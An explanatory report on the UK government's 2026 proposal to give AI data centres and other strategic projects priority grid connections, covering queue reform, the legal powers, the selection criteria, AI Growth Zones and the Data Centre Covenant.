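# The UK government's proposal to give AI data centres priority grid connections

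## How projects get a grid connection in Great Britain, and why the queue grew

On 11 March 2026 the UK government proposed that projects it regards as strategically important, including large AI data centres, should get electricity connections ahead of others in Great Britain's queue. Its consultation, *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), ran until 15 April. The government said the chosen projects would be "at the front of the queue" as capacity came free. New homes were not among the proposed priorities. The law firm CMS reported that the Home Builders Federation, the house builders' trade body, had warned that a shortage of grid capacity could then amount to a moratorium on building in some areas.

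The queue exists because the wires and substations serving each area can carry only so much power, and adding more takes years. Based on figures in *Curate* (2026), a consultation by the energy regulator Ofgem, sites waiting to connect by June 2025 had agreements to draw nearly three times Great Britain's peak electricity demand.

### Megawatts, wires and the bodies in charge

Engineers measure the size of a connection in megawatts (MW). A megawatt is a million watts, about what a few hundred kettles draw when boiling at once, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). A connection agreement sets the most power a site may draw at any moment, which can be well above what it draws on an ordinary day.

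Electricity travels over the transmission network, a high-voltage national system of pylons, cables and large substations, and over lower-voltage regional distribution networks, which serve most homes and businesses. A demand connection is for a site that uses electricity, such as a housing estate or steelworks, rather than one that generates it, such as a wind farm or power station.

National Grid Electricity Transmission owns the transmission network in England and Wales, separate companies own it in Scotland, and distribution network operators (DNOs) own the regional networks. These companies design and build connections, but a developer connecting at transmission level signs its contract with the National Energy System Operator (NESO), the public body that balances supply and demand and manages the transmission queue. Ofgem, the independent regulator, licenses the companies and approves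 or rejects changes to the connection rules. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) sets policy and issued the March consultation.

The rules are set out in the licences, in industry codes that work as a contract among the companies, and in newer documents called methodologies. The UK Government says minor administrative changes to them take several weeks and substantial changes take multiple years, so ministers took temporary powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act 2025 to amend the rules directly.

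### From application to live connection

A developer that wants to connect a 100 MW data centre in England directly to the transmission network first meets NESO and the transmission owner. According to NESO's *Your Connections journey*, it then submits an application giving the capacity it wants, the type of project, the connection point, an outline timetable and technical data. It pays a fee and must show that it owns the land or has opened talks with the owner. Under the reformed process, NESO will accept applications only in set windows, probably two a year.

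If NESO finds that the project is ready to proceed, the project goes forward for a full offer. National Grid's *What to expect end to end on your connections journey* describes the next steps. Once NESO has the fee and a technically competent application, a three-month period begins in which the transmission owner's engineers model how 100 MW of new demand would affect the network. They work out whether existing lines and transformers can carry the extra current without exceeding their ratings, whether the voltage stays stable, and how large the circuit breakers must be to cope with a fault. They then choose the most economic design that meets the security standard, cost it and pass the offer to NESO, which issues it to the developer.

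After signing, the developer accepts milestones and posts securities, a financial guarantee against its liabilities if it pulls out. A developer that misses a milestone commonly applies to modify its agreement, and the engineers then study the project again for a later connection date. If it does not apply, NESO may eventually terminate the contract.

Meanwhile, National Grid works out where the project will connect to the network. If a nearby substation has room, the company may extend it to add a connection point. If not, National Grid may need to build a new substation, which requires its own site search, land rights, planning consent and local consultation. The developer must get planning permission for its own works separately. Once the developer confirms its final investment decision, which commits the money to build, National Grid awards contracts and construction begins.

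About a year before the site is due to start, the two sides begin safety and technical checks, and NESO schedules outages on parts of the network so crews can connect the new equipment. NESO then issues an Energisation Operational Notification, and the site can go live. It is unlikely to draw its full 100 MW immediately. In written evidence to Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee, NESO said industry feedback was that data centres take seven years on average to build up their demand after connecting.

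A developer connecting to a regional network applies to the DNO instead, and can do so at any time of year because application windows apply only to the transmission process. Limited capacity is much the same constraint here. National Grid Electricity Distribution's *NGED's Customer Guide to Milestones* (2025) explains that each area of network has a finite capacity, and that once customers have taken all of it, the company may have to reinforce the network before it can connect anyone else. If a regional project is likely to affect the transmission system, the DNO must also ask NESO to assess the impact. The project can therefore be delayed by work on the transmission network even though it doesn't connect to that network directly.

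### Why "first come, first served" broke down

For years a project's place in the queue depended on when it applied. That worked while there were few applications, but it works badly when many applicants never build, because engineers have to plan each connection as though every project ahead of it will be built.

If three 100 MW projects sign agreements for all 300 MW of a substation's spare capacity and then do nothing, a fourth developer with land, planning permission and money must wait for a new line. If the first three eventually give up, the fourth has waited for no reason and the new line may have been unnecessary. This problem was familiar by 2023. The Energy Networks Association, which represents the network companies, reported that customers would never complete up to 60% of the transmission projects with a connection offer, and that customers were not ready to connect in the order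 they had applied.

The queue first became a severe problem among generation and storage projects. NESO (2025) reported that it had grown tenfold in five years and held more than 700 GW of these projects, around four times what the country would need for clean power in 2030.

The replacement is TMO4+, a package of reforms that Ofgem approved in April 2025. Its slogan is "first ready and needed, first connected". Projects that pass its tests of readiness and need reach Gate 2, where they can secure a connection date, a connection point and a place in the queue. Projects that fail get a Gate 1 offer, which has no confirmed connection date according to NESO's *About Connections Reform*, but their developers can try again in a later window. NESO applied the tests to projects already in the queue as well as to new ones.

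In practice, generation projects face a stricter test at Gate 2 than demand projects, and much of the later trouble with data centres follows from that. A solar farm or a battery must be ready, and in general it must also fit the Clean Power 2030 Action Plan. The plan sets out how much of each technology the government wants in each of 11 transmission and 8 distribution zones by 2030 and 2035. A battery in a zone that already has enough batteries will usually fail, however ready it is. No equivalent plan exists for demand. A data centre must formally pass the same "strategic alignment" test, but one way to pass is to be a kind of project the plan does not cover, and the UK Government notes that all demand projects currently qualify this way. A demand project has therefore had to prove only readiness, which mostly means rights over the land.

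The results NESO announced in December 2025 show that the filter roughly halved the queue for generation and storage but left the demand queue about as long as before. NESO moved 283 GW of generation and storage forward and left out more than 300 GW of projects. On the demand side, 99 GW at transmission level entered the new pipeline, slightly more than the 96 GW that had been waiting in June.

Ofgem found that at least 9 GW of the data centres in the transmission queue had begun as battery projects, whose developers switched their requests to data centres between May 2024 and August 2025. Several stakeholders told the regulator to expect more switching at the next application window, partly because of the reforms.

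A place in the new pipeline was also not yet a firm offer, because engineers first had to study the reordered network. According to National Grid's *Connections Reform Phase 1* (2026), the company had sent NESO 298 offers for England and Wales by 4 August 2026. These made up about 92% of the first phase, which covers customers hoping to connect by 2030.

### How long the demand queue is

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the capacity in demand offers rose from 41 GW to 125 GW. Nearly all of the increase was at transmission level, where capacity rose from 17 GW to 96 GW (Ofgem rounds the last figure to 97). Distribution capacity rose from 24 GW to 29 GW.

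The best-known statistic about the queue, growth of 460% in six months, covers only demand waiting to connect to the transmission network, which rose from 17 GW to 96 GW. Queued demand across the transmission and distribution networks together roughly tripled. *The UK tech energy grab* (Kobie, 2026) applies the 460% figure to grid connections of all types, which considerably overstates the growth.

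Some of the surge may have come from projects rushing to apply before a deadline. NESO paused applications on 29 January 2025 to carry out the reform, but let new demand projects apply until 21 March. An offer takes about three months to prepare, so the last of those applications would have led to offers around the end of June.

Counts of the data centres in the queue vary because they cover different networks and use different surveys. The lowest count, reported in NESO's *Demand Call for Input* (2026), comes from a voluntary survey, so it leaves out data centres whose developers did not reply.

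| Figure | What it covers | Given by |
|---|---|---|
| 125 GW | All demand, both networks, June 2025 | Ofgem |
| 96 GW | All demand, transmission only, June 2025 | UK Government |
| About 140 data centres, 50 GW | Transmission only, replies to the voluntary survey | NESO |
| 173 data centres, nearly 59 GW | Transmission only, a fuller count | NESO |
| About 315 data centres, 73 GW | Both networks | Ofgem |

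Subtracting the 59 GW from the 73 GW leaves about 14 GW of data centres on the regional networks. The government put the entire queue at 889 GW in an annex to its consultation, of which 737 GW was generation, storage and interconnectors (cables to other countries). That leaves 152 GW for demand, which is 27 GW more than the 125 GW figure. The government did not explain the difference.

Data centres therefore make up nearly 60% of the demand queue. The next largest groups in NESO's survey were energy storage, which NESO counts separately from demand in the reform, and hydrogen electrolysers, at 15 GW. Ports came to 3 GW and industrial demand to less than 1 GW. Housing has no category of its own, which is unsurprising because the survey covered transmission customers and most homes connect through a DNO.

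The data centres in the queue are also far larger than the ones now running. According to NESO, the average site in Great Britain had a capacity of 12 MW in 2025, and almost all operating data centre capacity was on distribution networks. In the queue, 206 projects of 100 MW or more account for 93% of the data centre capacity. The 40 largest, each 500 MW or more, total 31 GW.

National electricity demand peaked at 45 GW in the winter of 2025/26. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the data centres now running in the UK have a capacity of about 2 GW and use about 2.5% of the country's electricity. It also cites a government estimate that the country will need around 6 GW by 2030. NESO forecast 5.2 GW for the same year.

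The comparison with 2030 is a little unfair because connection dates in the queue run as late as 2039, but the total is implausibly large even over that longer period. Ofgem calculated that building all 73 GW would cost about £693 billion, or 23% of the UK's annual economic output. It compared this with a Bloomberg estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026. NESO does not expect all of the capacity to connect.

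It is harder to establish how much of the queue is unlikely to be built. In NESO's survey, 32% of data centre projects had secured an off-taker, meaning a customer for the computing capacity. Many of the rest said that a customer was waiting for a firm connection date before signing, so the lack of a customer may be as much a result of the queue as a sign of a weak project. NESO treats the replies as a record of developers' intentions, not of what they can deliver.

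### Cheap to hold, valuable to have

Ofgem distinguishes two kinds of doubtful project, non-viable and speculative. Non-viable projects are unlikely ever to draw power, perhaps because they cannot get planning permission or finance. Speculative projects have no credible end user, or have a developer that does not clearly have the intention and ability to complete them. Both kinds stay in the queue because a place is scarce and therefore valuable, yet developers pay very little for it. The UK Government describes this as a market failure.

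A field with planning permission and a grid connection is worth far more to a data centre company than a field without them, because the wait for power is now one of the main limits on building data centres anywhere. Ofgem describes firms, known as powered land developers, that assemble land, planning permission and a grid connection, then sell the package to someone else to build on. Some landowners do the same with their own property. A powered land developer may need to sell only one or two of its sites to make a good return on all of them.

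Joining the queue has traditionally cost little more than the studies and administration that an application requires. The holder of a place then has the right to connect but no obligation to build. Greenberg Traurig's *The New Race for Power*, a law firm's commentary, compares this to a free call option, a financial contract that lets its owner buy something later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the site becomes valuable and otherwise can walk away having lost very little. As long as a place costs almost nothing to keep, the holder has little reason to give it up early.

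Companies can lengthen the queue in good faith. A company that fully intends to build one data centre may apply for connections at several sites, since any of them could fall through because of problems with land, planning or the grid. The extra applications are a sensible precaution, but they represent demand that will never appear. They also make capacity look even scarcer, which makes a place in the queue more valuable and encourages more applications.

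Projects that will never be built cause problems for others while they sit in the queue. Network companies use the queue to decide what to build, so an inflated one can lead them to plan reinforcements in the wrong places or on the wrong scale, and consumers pay for the network through their bills. Engineers spend time on studies for these projects. Developers who are ready to build get later connection dates, and some may lose their investors while they wait.

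The case that speculation has swollen the demand queue is strong but indirect. Ministers infer it from how fast the queue has grown, and Ofgem infers it from the incentives and the queue's total size. Neither has published a count of speculative projects, which would be difficult to produce because a serious plan can be abandoned within a year. Interest in AI has also grown enormously, and some of the new demand is certainly real.

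Even if every project in the queue were serious, the network might not be able to connect them all for years. Charging more for a place would drive out people who do not intend to build, but it would not settle whether a port, a data centre or a housing estate should connect first. Under the rules in March 2026, neither NESO nor the network companies could move a particular demand project up the queue on the grounds that the government thought it important. Ministers proposed to change that while Ofgem worked on making places harder to hold.

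## What the government proposed in March 2026

The consultation that DESNZ opened on 11 March contained three proposals. The first would make it harder for any data centre to enter the queue or stay in it. The second would let projects on a government list connect ahead of others. The third, which ministers said they were only exploring, would tie data centre connections to a national strategy.

The UK Government set four objectives for the package:

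- reduce speculation and oversubscription, so that the process for connecting demand is fair and efficient
- give strategic projects faster access to the network, with connections before 2030 for critical sites where possible
- balance faster connections against the cost of the electricity system and the security of supply
- use similar processes on the transmission and distribution networks, as far as practicable

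The first two objectives conflict somewhat, because putting chosen projects first is less fair to those they overtake. The government responded that priority would go to "a considered number of vital strategic projects", but did not say how many.

### The three proposals

Proposal 1 covers only data centres. Ofgem would design tougher conditions for holding a place in the queue, chiefly a new financial requirement, and the government would make sure the rules changed quickly. The conditions would apply to new applicants and to data centres that already have a connection agreement. Ministers expected weaker projects to leave voluntarily once a place cost more to keep. DESNZ asked no detailed questions about this proposal and referred respondents to Ofgem.

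The priority would come from Proposal 2, which would give NESO and the network companies three ways to favour a strategic project. They could offer it capacity that another project gives up, reserve capacity for it before it is ready to apply, or rank it first when NESO assesses a batch of applications together. All three would be open to any type of strategic demand.

Proposal 3 would match data centre connections to a national plan, as TMO4+ already does for generation and storage. The government was writing a data centre strategy, which it suggested could set regional infrastructure targets. NESO and the network companies would then align data centre connections with those targets. If this worked as it does for generation, even a data centre that was ready could miss out because its region already had enough data centres. The government said it would consider protections for viable projects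 at an advanced stage. It also hoped the targets would steer developers towards places where the network has spare capacity.

DESNZ also asked for views on two further ideas without proposing either. One was to require very large users, such as data centres, to accept a minimum level of flexibility as a condition of connecting, so that NESO could limit their demand when the system is under stress. The other was to auction some of the capacity meant for strategic projects, for instance where several large sites want the same spare capacity. An auction would favour the highest bidders, which are more likely to be data centres than ports.

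### Priority for a list of projects

The proposal would give priority only to projects that ministers had identified in a published plan, so an AI data centre outside that plan would not qualify.

The government committed to including AI Growth Zones, the areas it has designated for large AI data centres. Clark and colleagues count five zones, each capable of supporting more than 500 MW. At 500 MW each, the zones would total 2.5 GW, compared with 73 GW of data centres in the queue. Ministers could also list data centres outside the zones, but most of the queue would benefit only if they listed a great many.

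The list could also include other kinds of project, and the UK Government mentioned vehicle charging hubs and factories switching to electricity. It also published four hypothetical cases to show how priority might work. Two are unrelated to AI: a port that needs 50 MW to electrify its equipment and a green steel plant that needs 100 MW. The other two are a 200 MW AI data centre and a future growth zone.

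In the 200 MW case, another data centre loses its chance of extra capacity. It is ahead of the strategic project in the queue but isn't on the list, so NESO passes over it when capacity becomes free. It still connects on its original date. A data centre in that position would also have to meet the tougher conditions in Proposal 1. Most data centres in the queue would therefore probably face higher costs and get no priority.

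The popular reading does have some basis. Growth zones were the only projects the government promised to list, although others, such as a port or a steelworks, might also get a place. The government also expected the reallocation of released capacity to help growth zones in particular connect before 2030.

### The legal powers

The government said the reforms would not arrive fast enough without new powers. Under the usual process, a company that is party to a code proposes an amendment, and Ofgem can propose one only if it has opened a formal exercise called a Significant Code Review. That process is slow and might well have finished after NESO reopened the queue and let in another wave of speculative applications.

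The Planning and Infrastructure Act became law on 18 December 2025. Sections 14 and 17 give powers to the Secretary of State and to the Gas and Electricity Markets Authority, Ofgem's governing body. Either may use them, but only to improve the process for managing connections. Under the Act, this may include changing the order in which connections are made.

**Section 14** allows changes to the licences, industry codes and methodologies. It is the main tool for both Proposal 1 and Proposal 2, and DESNZ published draft wording for Proposal 2. NESO can already designate certain projects for special treatment, such as those critical to security of supply. The draft would add a category for demand projects identified by the government. NESO would have to treat these projects as if it had designated them itself.

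Projects chosen by the government would receive less outside scrutiny than those chosen by NESO. When NESO wants to designate a project, it must consult the public for at least 28 days and then submit its decision to Ofgem, which then has 28 days to reject it. The draft would remove both steps when the Secretary of State directs NESO to prioritise a project. The minister would have to identify the project, issue the direction before the application window closes, and explain why it falls within a designated plan. Competing developers could read the reasons but would have no opportunity under the draft to object beforehand.

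**Section 17** goes further by allowing the Secretary of State or the Authority to direct NESO or a network company to modify individual connection agreements that developers have already signed. DESNZ described it as a fallback for Proposal 1, in case changing the general rules was not enough to bind data centres with existing agreements.

Section 18 lets the Secretary of State designate a document as strategic by statutory instrument, a form of secondary legislation. NESO and the network companies must then "have regard to" the document when they manage connections. The government planned to publish its list of strategic projects in such a document.

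A network company with a duty to have regard to the document must take it into account, but may depart from it for good reasons. Listing a project under section 18 would therefore not by itself secure it a better place in the queue. The binding requirements would come from the changes under section 14, including a draft licence condition that would require NESO to reserve capacity when the Secretary of State directed it to. Ministers need both sections for the scheme to work as they described it.

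According to CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026), the government and Ofgem can use the temporary powers in sections 14 and 17 until December 2028. Section 18 has no end date, so a future government could still add projects to the list by designating new strategic documents after the power to rewrite the codes had expired.

### Transmission first, regional networks later

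The UK Government planned to introduce the changes in two phases, timed around NESO's application windows.

Phase 1 would come before NESO accepted new applications for the transmission network. The tougher conditions for data centres would take effect on both networks, and the priority mechanisms would start at transmission level. The order matters because reopening the queue first would encourage developers to join on the old, easier terms. Developers with data centres already in the queue would also have time to decide whether to keep their places.

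Phase 2 would start with the second application window. It would add a test of alignment with a data centre strategy, and any further readiness tests Ofgem thought necessary. The second window could open within months of the first if the strategy was ready.

Proposal 1 would start on the transmission and distribution networks at the same time, as far as possible. If only one network charged more for a place, speculative developers could move their applications to the other.

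Proposal 2 would apply to the regional networks later. The methodologies and code that DESNZ wanted to amend do not cover demand projects connecting through a DNO, so the draft wording would not give those projects priority. The government said it could either bring some of them within NESO's methodologies or design a parallel process for the DNOs. It left the necessary rule changes out of the consultation and promised only to extend priority to these projects "as soon as possible". DESNZ revised this part of the document the day after publication to clarify the timing.

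A vehicle charging hub that connects to a regional network could therefore be on the list but gain nothing from it at first. The government would then miss its objective of treating projects on both networks similarly, at least until the second set of rules was in place.

### From the growth zone paper to the Covenant

The main ideas were several months old by March. In its Modern Industrial Strategy, the government had announced that ministers would use the planned powers to designate the strategy, so that network companies could prioritise projects with high economic value. On 6 November 2025 Ofgem said it would act urgently against speculation in the demand queue.

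A week later, on 13 November, the UK Government published *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, promising to remove speculative demand from the queue, then reallocate the released capacity and reserve future capacity for growth zones, "amongst other strategically important projects". Although the paper was about AI, ministers did not promise that only data centres would benefit. The March proposals follow this plan closely.

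Ofgem's call for input of 13 February, *Demand Connections Reform* (2026), divided the work into three parts. "Curate" would remove projects that were unlikely to be viable, "Plan" would prioritise strategic ones, and "Connect" would speed up building connections. Ofgem leads Curate, DESNZ leads Plan, and they share Connect. The March consultation was mainly about Plan but also covered using the new powers for Curate.

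The two exercises overlapped by two days, since Ofgem's call closed on 13 March. The call drew more than 100 responses, including views on a possible levy on data centres, according to Ofgem's *Strategic energy planning and connections reform in 2026* (2026). Ofgem also said it was supporting the government's plans for priority connections and expected a programme in several stages, with changes during 2026. Ofgem published its *Summary of Call for Input Responses* (2026) on 16 June.

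Detailed proposals for Curate followed on 29 July. Bambridge (2026) reported in *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem ‘speculative’ data centers* that Ofgem had proposed new requirements to stop speculative projects from securing scarce capacity. They included the financial commitment that the government had been counting on in Proposal 1.

Keir Starmer was prime minister when DESNZ opened its consultation, but by late October Andy Burnham had replaced him at the head of the Labour government. Burnham's government announced the Data Centre Covenant (Alexander, 2026, *'Completely lacking in teeth'*) on 28 October, alongside the Budget of the new chancellor, John Healey (Woollacott, 2026, *Data Centre Covenant*).

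The new leadership kept the priority policy and added conditions. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests that strategic data centres must meet to qualify for extra government help. Clark and colleagues describe the Covenant as voluntary, meaning that a developer can ignore it without breaking any rule but then cannot qualify for the help.

The Covenant largely restates the March plan for the grid. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026), the government will use the Planning and Infrastructure Act to reserve and reallocate connections, and a new Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the Minister for AI, will coordinate support. The government also intends to help transfer existing data centre contracts with connection dates before 2030 to strategically important data centres, a measure that goes beyond the three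 priority mechanisms in the consultation.

The Covenant is a policy on data centres, so the prospects of ports, steelworks and charging hubs still depend on what ministers decide about the March proposals.

### What was still only a proposal in December 2026

The powers in the Act are law, but there is no sign that ministers had used them by early December 2026 to give any demand project priority.

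| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Powers in the Planning and Infrastructure Act | In law since December 2025 |
| Tougher conditions for data centres | Ofgem proposed them in July; no sign of a final decision |
| Priority at transmission level | Draft wording from March; no sign of changes to the codes |
| Priority on regional networks | An intention, with no draft wording in the consultation |
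| List of strategic projects | No sign of a designated list |
| Alignment with a data centre strategy | An option the government was exploring in March; no sign of a decision |
| Data Centre Covenant | Published, but voluntary and without a definition of "strategic" |
| New applications for transmission connections | No sign that NESO has reopened them |

DESNZ said to expect a summary of responses within 12 weeks of the closing date, by 8 July. At the end of May, the government's consultation page still read "We are analysing your feedback". No government response published since then has been found.

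The Covenant is better evidence of how far the policy had got. In late October ministers still described reserving and reallocating capacity as future steps. Bot Mutiny also quotes a promise to define a strategic data centre and give further criteria "in due course". Ministers could have listed the growth zones before settling a general definition, but they are unlikely to have designated a full list of strategic data centres without one.

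The position on new applications is less clear. NESO consulted between 17 March and 21 April on changes to its methodologies for the next application window, then submitted them to Ofgem, which has the final say. In July, National Grid was still preparing offers in batches for the first phase of the reordered queue, according to its *Offers, pipeline and application windows*.

The timetable for Ofgem's reforms also suggests that the pause on new transmission applications continued, if ministers have kept to their plan. The government wanted the tougher conditions for data centres in force before NESO reopened the queue, and on 20 November *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) still described Ofgem's fee as "proposed".

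## Which projects count as strategic, and what they must offer

By early December 2026 ministers did not appear to have published a list of strategic projects or final rules for choosing them. The best guide to which projects might be listed is "Definition of Strategic Demand", an annex to the March consultation, although it does not define the term. In it the UK Government described how it picks projects for the Connections Accelerator Service, an existing scheme for important projects stuck in the queue. It was still considering how to adapt that process to its new powers.

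### How the Connections Accelerator Service picks projects

The service grew out of an informal arrangement in which officials helped a few flagship projects through the connections process. The government credits that arrangement with securing or safeguarding more than £35 billion of investment in projects including data centres, battery factories and steelworks, but does not estimate how much of it would have gone ahead anyway. A pilot of the full service began in December 2025, and by March it was supporting projects including factories, data centres, prisons and hospitals.

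Through the service, officials, engineers and regulators look for a connection that could come sooner, such as one that starts small and grows, or one that the network operator can cut back when the lines are congested. This help does not move a project up the queue, but the March proposals would give some of these projects priority.

A developer can enter the service only if a government department or a mayoral authority, an English regional body led by an elected mayor, sponsors the project. The sponsor fills in a standard template and must check that the project is credible and its data accurate. The service also considers nominations from devolved governments, but the annex lists only departments and mayoral authorities as sponsors. A project backed by the Scottish Government might therefore still need a UK government department to sponsor it.

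Sponsors have a stake in the projects they check. For example, a mayor who badly wants a £3 billion campus in the region must also check the developer's claims about it.

Officials then score the project from 1 to 4 on each relevant criterion and add up the results. They normally use one of two sets:

- **Economic:** capital investment, long-term jobs created or safeguarded, and how well the project's sector fits the growth priorities in the Industrial Strategy
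- **Social:** alignment with one of the government's missions other than growth, and level of impact, including a department's view of how critical the project is to its objectives

A project that fits both sets gets a "holistic" score, a term the government does not explain. Officials can also give either kind of project a "boost" for national security or for exceptional circumstances such as public interest.

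Projects that meet the minimum criteria go onto regional lists that match the network companies' areas. Which of them are feasible then depends partly on local network conditions. Departments and network companies comment on the projects in each area, and only a small number get into the service because the network companies have limited resources.

### Scoring a data centre and a hospital

Two invented projects show how the criteria might work. The first is a 300 MW AI data centre that would cost £3 billion and create 150 permanent jobs. The second is a £700 million hospital that needs 8 MW and has the health department's support. The scores below are also invented, because the government has not published what a project must do to earn a 1 or a 4.

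| Criterion | AI data centre | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 4 | Not scored |
| Long-term jobs | 2 | Not scored |
| Fit with growth sectors | 4 | Not scored |
| Alignment with a mission | Not scored | 4 |
| Level of impact | Not scored | 4 |
| **Total** | **10 out of 12** | **8 out of 8** |

The data centre does well on investment, and on sector because the Industrial Strategy treats AI as a priority. It does poorly on jobs, which is realistic. Clark and colleagues cite a £10 billion campus in Blyth, Northumberland, that could hold up to ten data centres. It should directly create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million invested.

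The hospital gets full marks but has the lower total, because there are three economic criteria and only two social ones. If officials compared raw totals, any data centre with 9 points or more would beat every hospital, prison and school. If they compared percentages, the hospital would win by 100% to 83%. Ranking the two groups separately would avoid the problem, and the government may intend to do that, since it says it groups projects to capture their distinct benefits. It has not said how many places each group would get.

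The boost could matter more than any of this. A data centre that handles defence work could claim one on national security grounds, and the hospital could argue that it serves the public interest. The government has not said how many points a boost is worth, so it might only break ties, or it might outweigh the rest of the score.

Regional shortlisting might help the hospital, because a network with little spare capacity can supply 8 MW far more easily than 300 MW. But a hospital of that size would probably connect through a DNO, where priority would come later.

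### From the service to the list

According to the consultation's glossary, only "some" of the service's projects would be eligible for priority, and only if ministers also named them in a designated document. The government did not explain how it would choose among them, or whether it could name a project that had not gone through the service. The consultation also leaves out how a rejected developer could appeal and how a stalled project would be removed from the document.

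Developers have good reason to treat the criteria as the likely test anyway. In a 2026 commentary on the consultation, Alec Whiter of the law firm Burges Salmon suggested that data centre companies start talking to departments and mayoral authorities before the rules take effect. Whiter also expected companies to find out how officials would assess their projects, then adjust them to get the "best score".

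Some of that adjustment would be useful, for example if a developer created more permanent jobs. But a developer can raise its score just by promising more. The annex makes sponsors responsible for checking the data they submit and lets them update it, but it describes no later check on whether the investment and jobs arrived.

### AI Growth Zones

Ministers have already committed to putting AI Growth Zones on the list. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) also promises in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) that every data centre project in a zone will qualify automatically for the Connections Accelerator Service, so these projects do not have to outscore others, such as hospitals or steelworks, to get help.

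The main requirement is a size of more than 500 MW. A Delivery Unit within DSIT looks for suitable sites and investors and takes them through an assessment, but the 2025 paper gives no scoring system for it. Once the government has designated a site, the unit gives it an account manager and a taskforce of developers, utilities and officials.

Available grid capacity can influence where a zone goes. In the consultation's hypothetical future zone, the government works with NESO and the transmission owner to find an area that could supply 500 MW in 2034. It then announces that it intends to create a zone there, before the developer has bought any land.

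The government had announced five zones by January 2026: Culham in Oxfordshire, the North East of England, North Wales, South Wales, and Lanarkshire in Scotland.

DSIT gave two main reasons for helping the zones first. It called slow grid connections the single biggest obstacle to establishing them, and it argued that help with power, planning and investment works best when the government concentrates it in a few places. The second argument makes some sense, because a site needs both a grid connection and planning permission, and it helps to arrange them together.

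Some zones could also ease pressure on the network. Scotland sometimes generates more wind power than the lines can carry, and a large user nearby can take some of the surplus. DSIT therefore promised data centres in zones an electricity discount from April 2027, worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. It did not offer one in Wales or Oxfordshire, so easing pressure on the network does not justify priority for all five zones.

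Designating a zone does not necessarily bring new development. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. EuropeanPowell (2026), in *Zoned by the Applicants*, reported that the figure was DSIT's estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no company had committed the money. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption had obtained this explanation through a freedom of information request. Ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the announcement, and developers planned no others.

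EuropeanPowell advised on the Spotlight report and is a critic of the programme, but the explanation of the £20 billion came from the department. The planning permissions arguably count in the zone's favour, since a project that has them is more likely to be built. The investment figure is more worrying because capital investment is one of the scoring criteria, and an estimate like this one could earn as many points as a signed contract unless officials treat the two differently.

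### Selection by ministerial direction

Once a project was on the list, the Secretary of State could direct NESO to treat it as a designated project. The draft changes to condition E17 of NESO's licence would exempt these directions from the public consultation and Ofgem approval required when NESO chooses a project itself.

A direction would also require less explanation than a designation by NESO. When NESO designates a project, it must publish its reasons and the effects of the designation. Most of its criteria concern the electricity system, such as security of supply or relieving congestion. A direction would only have to identify the project, explain why it falls within a designated plan and arrive before the application window closes.

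The minister would not have to describe the effect on other projects in the queue. The required explanation is also rather circular. Ministers write the plan and can name the project in it, so citing the relevant page might be enough.

A second draft condition, which covers directions to reserve capacity, is stricter. The minister would have to explain why the project is not yet ready for Gate 2 and confirm that they had considered the duties in section 3A of the Electricity Act, chiefly the duty to protect consumers. Reserving capacity for a project with no land is riskier than favouring one that is ready, which may be why this condition is stricter. Even so, it is hard to see why a minister should have to consider consumers only when reserving capacity.

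#### Speed and democratic choice

The government's main argument for using its new powers is speed. Once NESO has chosen a project, the public consultation and Ofgem's review could together take eight weeks or more. Since NESO will probably open only two application windows a year, a project that misses one by a few days could lose six months.

There is also a stronger, democratic argument. Whether the country needs a steelworks more than a data centre is a question about national priorities, and ministers answer to Parliament for such choices. NESO's expertise is in running an electricity system. It would remain responsible for security of supply, so a direction would not oblige it to connect a project that the network could not safely serve.

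Neither argument really requires ministers to skip consultation. A couple of months is short when connection dates are often years away, and ministers decide when to begin. They could publish a draft list, take comments and still issue their directions before the window closed. The March consultation did not commit them to consulting on a draft list. They would have to designate the final list by statutory instrument, which would at least put it before Parliament, but members may not look closely at individual projects.

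#### Discretion, lobbying and weak review

Whiter expected many in the industry to worry about central planning by people who lack technical or market knowledge, and about the process becoming highly political, nationally and locally. The scoring system would limit these problems only if ministers had to follow it. The draft licence condition doesn't refer to the scores, so a minister could list a project that scored badly.

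The need for a sponsor also makes access to government more valuable, and companies already have most of it. EuropeanPowell cites Spotlight on Corruption's finding that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations in ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. This is not evidence of favouritism, since ministers who want data centres built have to talk to the companies that build them. But these private conversations would matter more because a rival developer or a housing association would have no formal chance to object before a direction was issued.

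A developer that lost out could ask a court to review the decision. In such cases, courts generally consider whether a minister acted lawfully and rationally, and are reluctant to decide whether, for example, a port deserved the capacity more. A direction that followed the draft's three conditions would probably be hard to overturn.

The draft is also vague about what happens when a project that ministers chose changes after selection. If a project that NESO designated changes its technology, location or date, the developer must tell NESO, which then reconsiders whether the project should keep its status. For a project that ministers chose, the draft says only that NESO will "work with the UK Government" if the technology changes. At least 9 GW of the data centres in the queue began as battery projects, so the draft needs a firmer rule for such changes.

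### The Data Centre Covenant

Under the March consultation's proposals, strategic projects would have to offer little in return for priority. The Data Centre Covenant of 28 October changed this for data centres, but not for ports, factories or hospitals. Woollacott quotes the government describing the covenant as a "clear offer" of faster and more certain delivery in exchange for responsible development.

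HM Treasury encourages all data centres to meet the Covenant's five tests, although only strategic ones can earn the extra help by doing so.

| Test | Main expectations |
|---|---|
| Lower electricity bills | Cover any energy costs the site creates; make credible commitments for the grid capacity it requests; support flexibility and clean power |
| Local communities | Agree a Local Benefit Plan with substantial investment, linked to the size of the development |
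| Environmental standards | Design new sites to be energy efficient; limit use of public water; reuse waste heat where there is a viable local user; report annually |
| Jobs and supply chains | Create local jobs and paid apprenticeships; favour UK suppliers; contribute to British AI hardware |
| Security | Provide reliable computing for the NHS and other public services; work with the National Cyber Security Centre; share relevant information with government |

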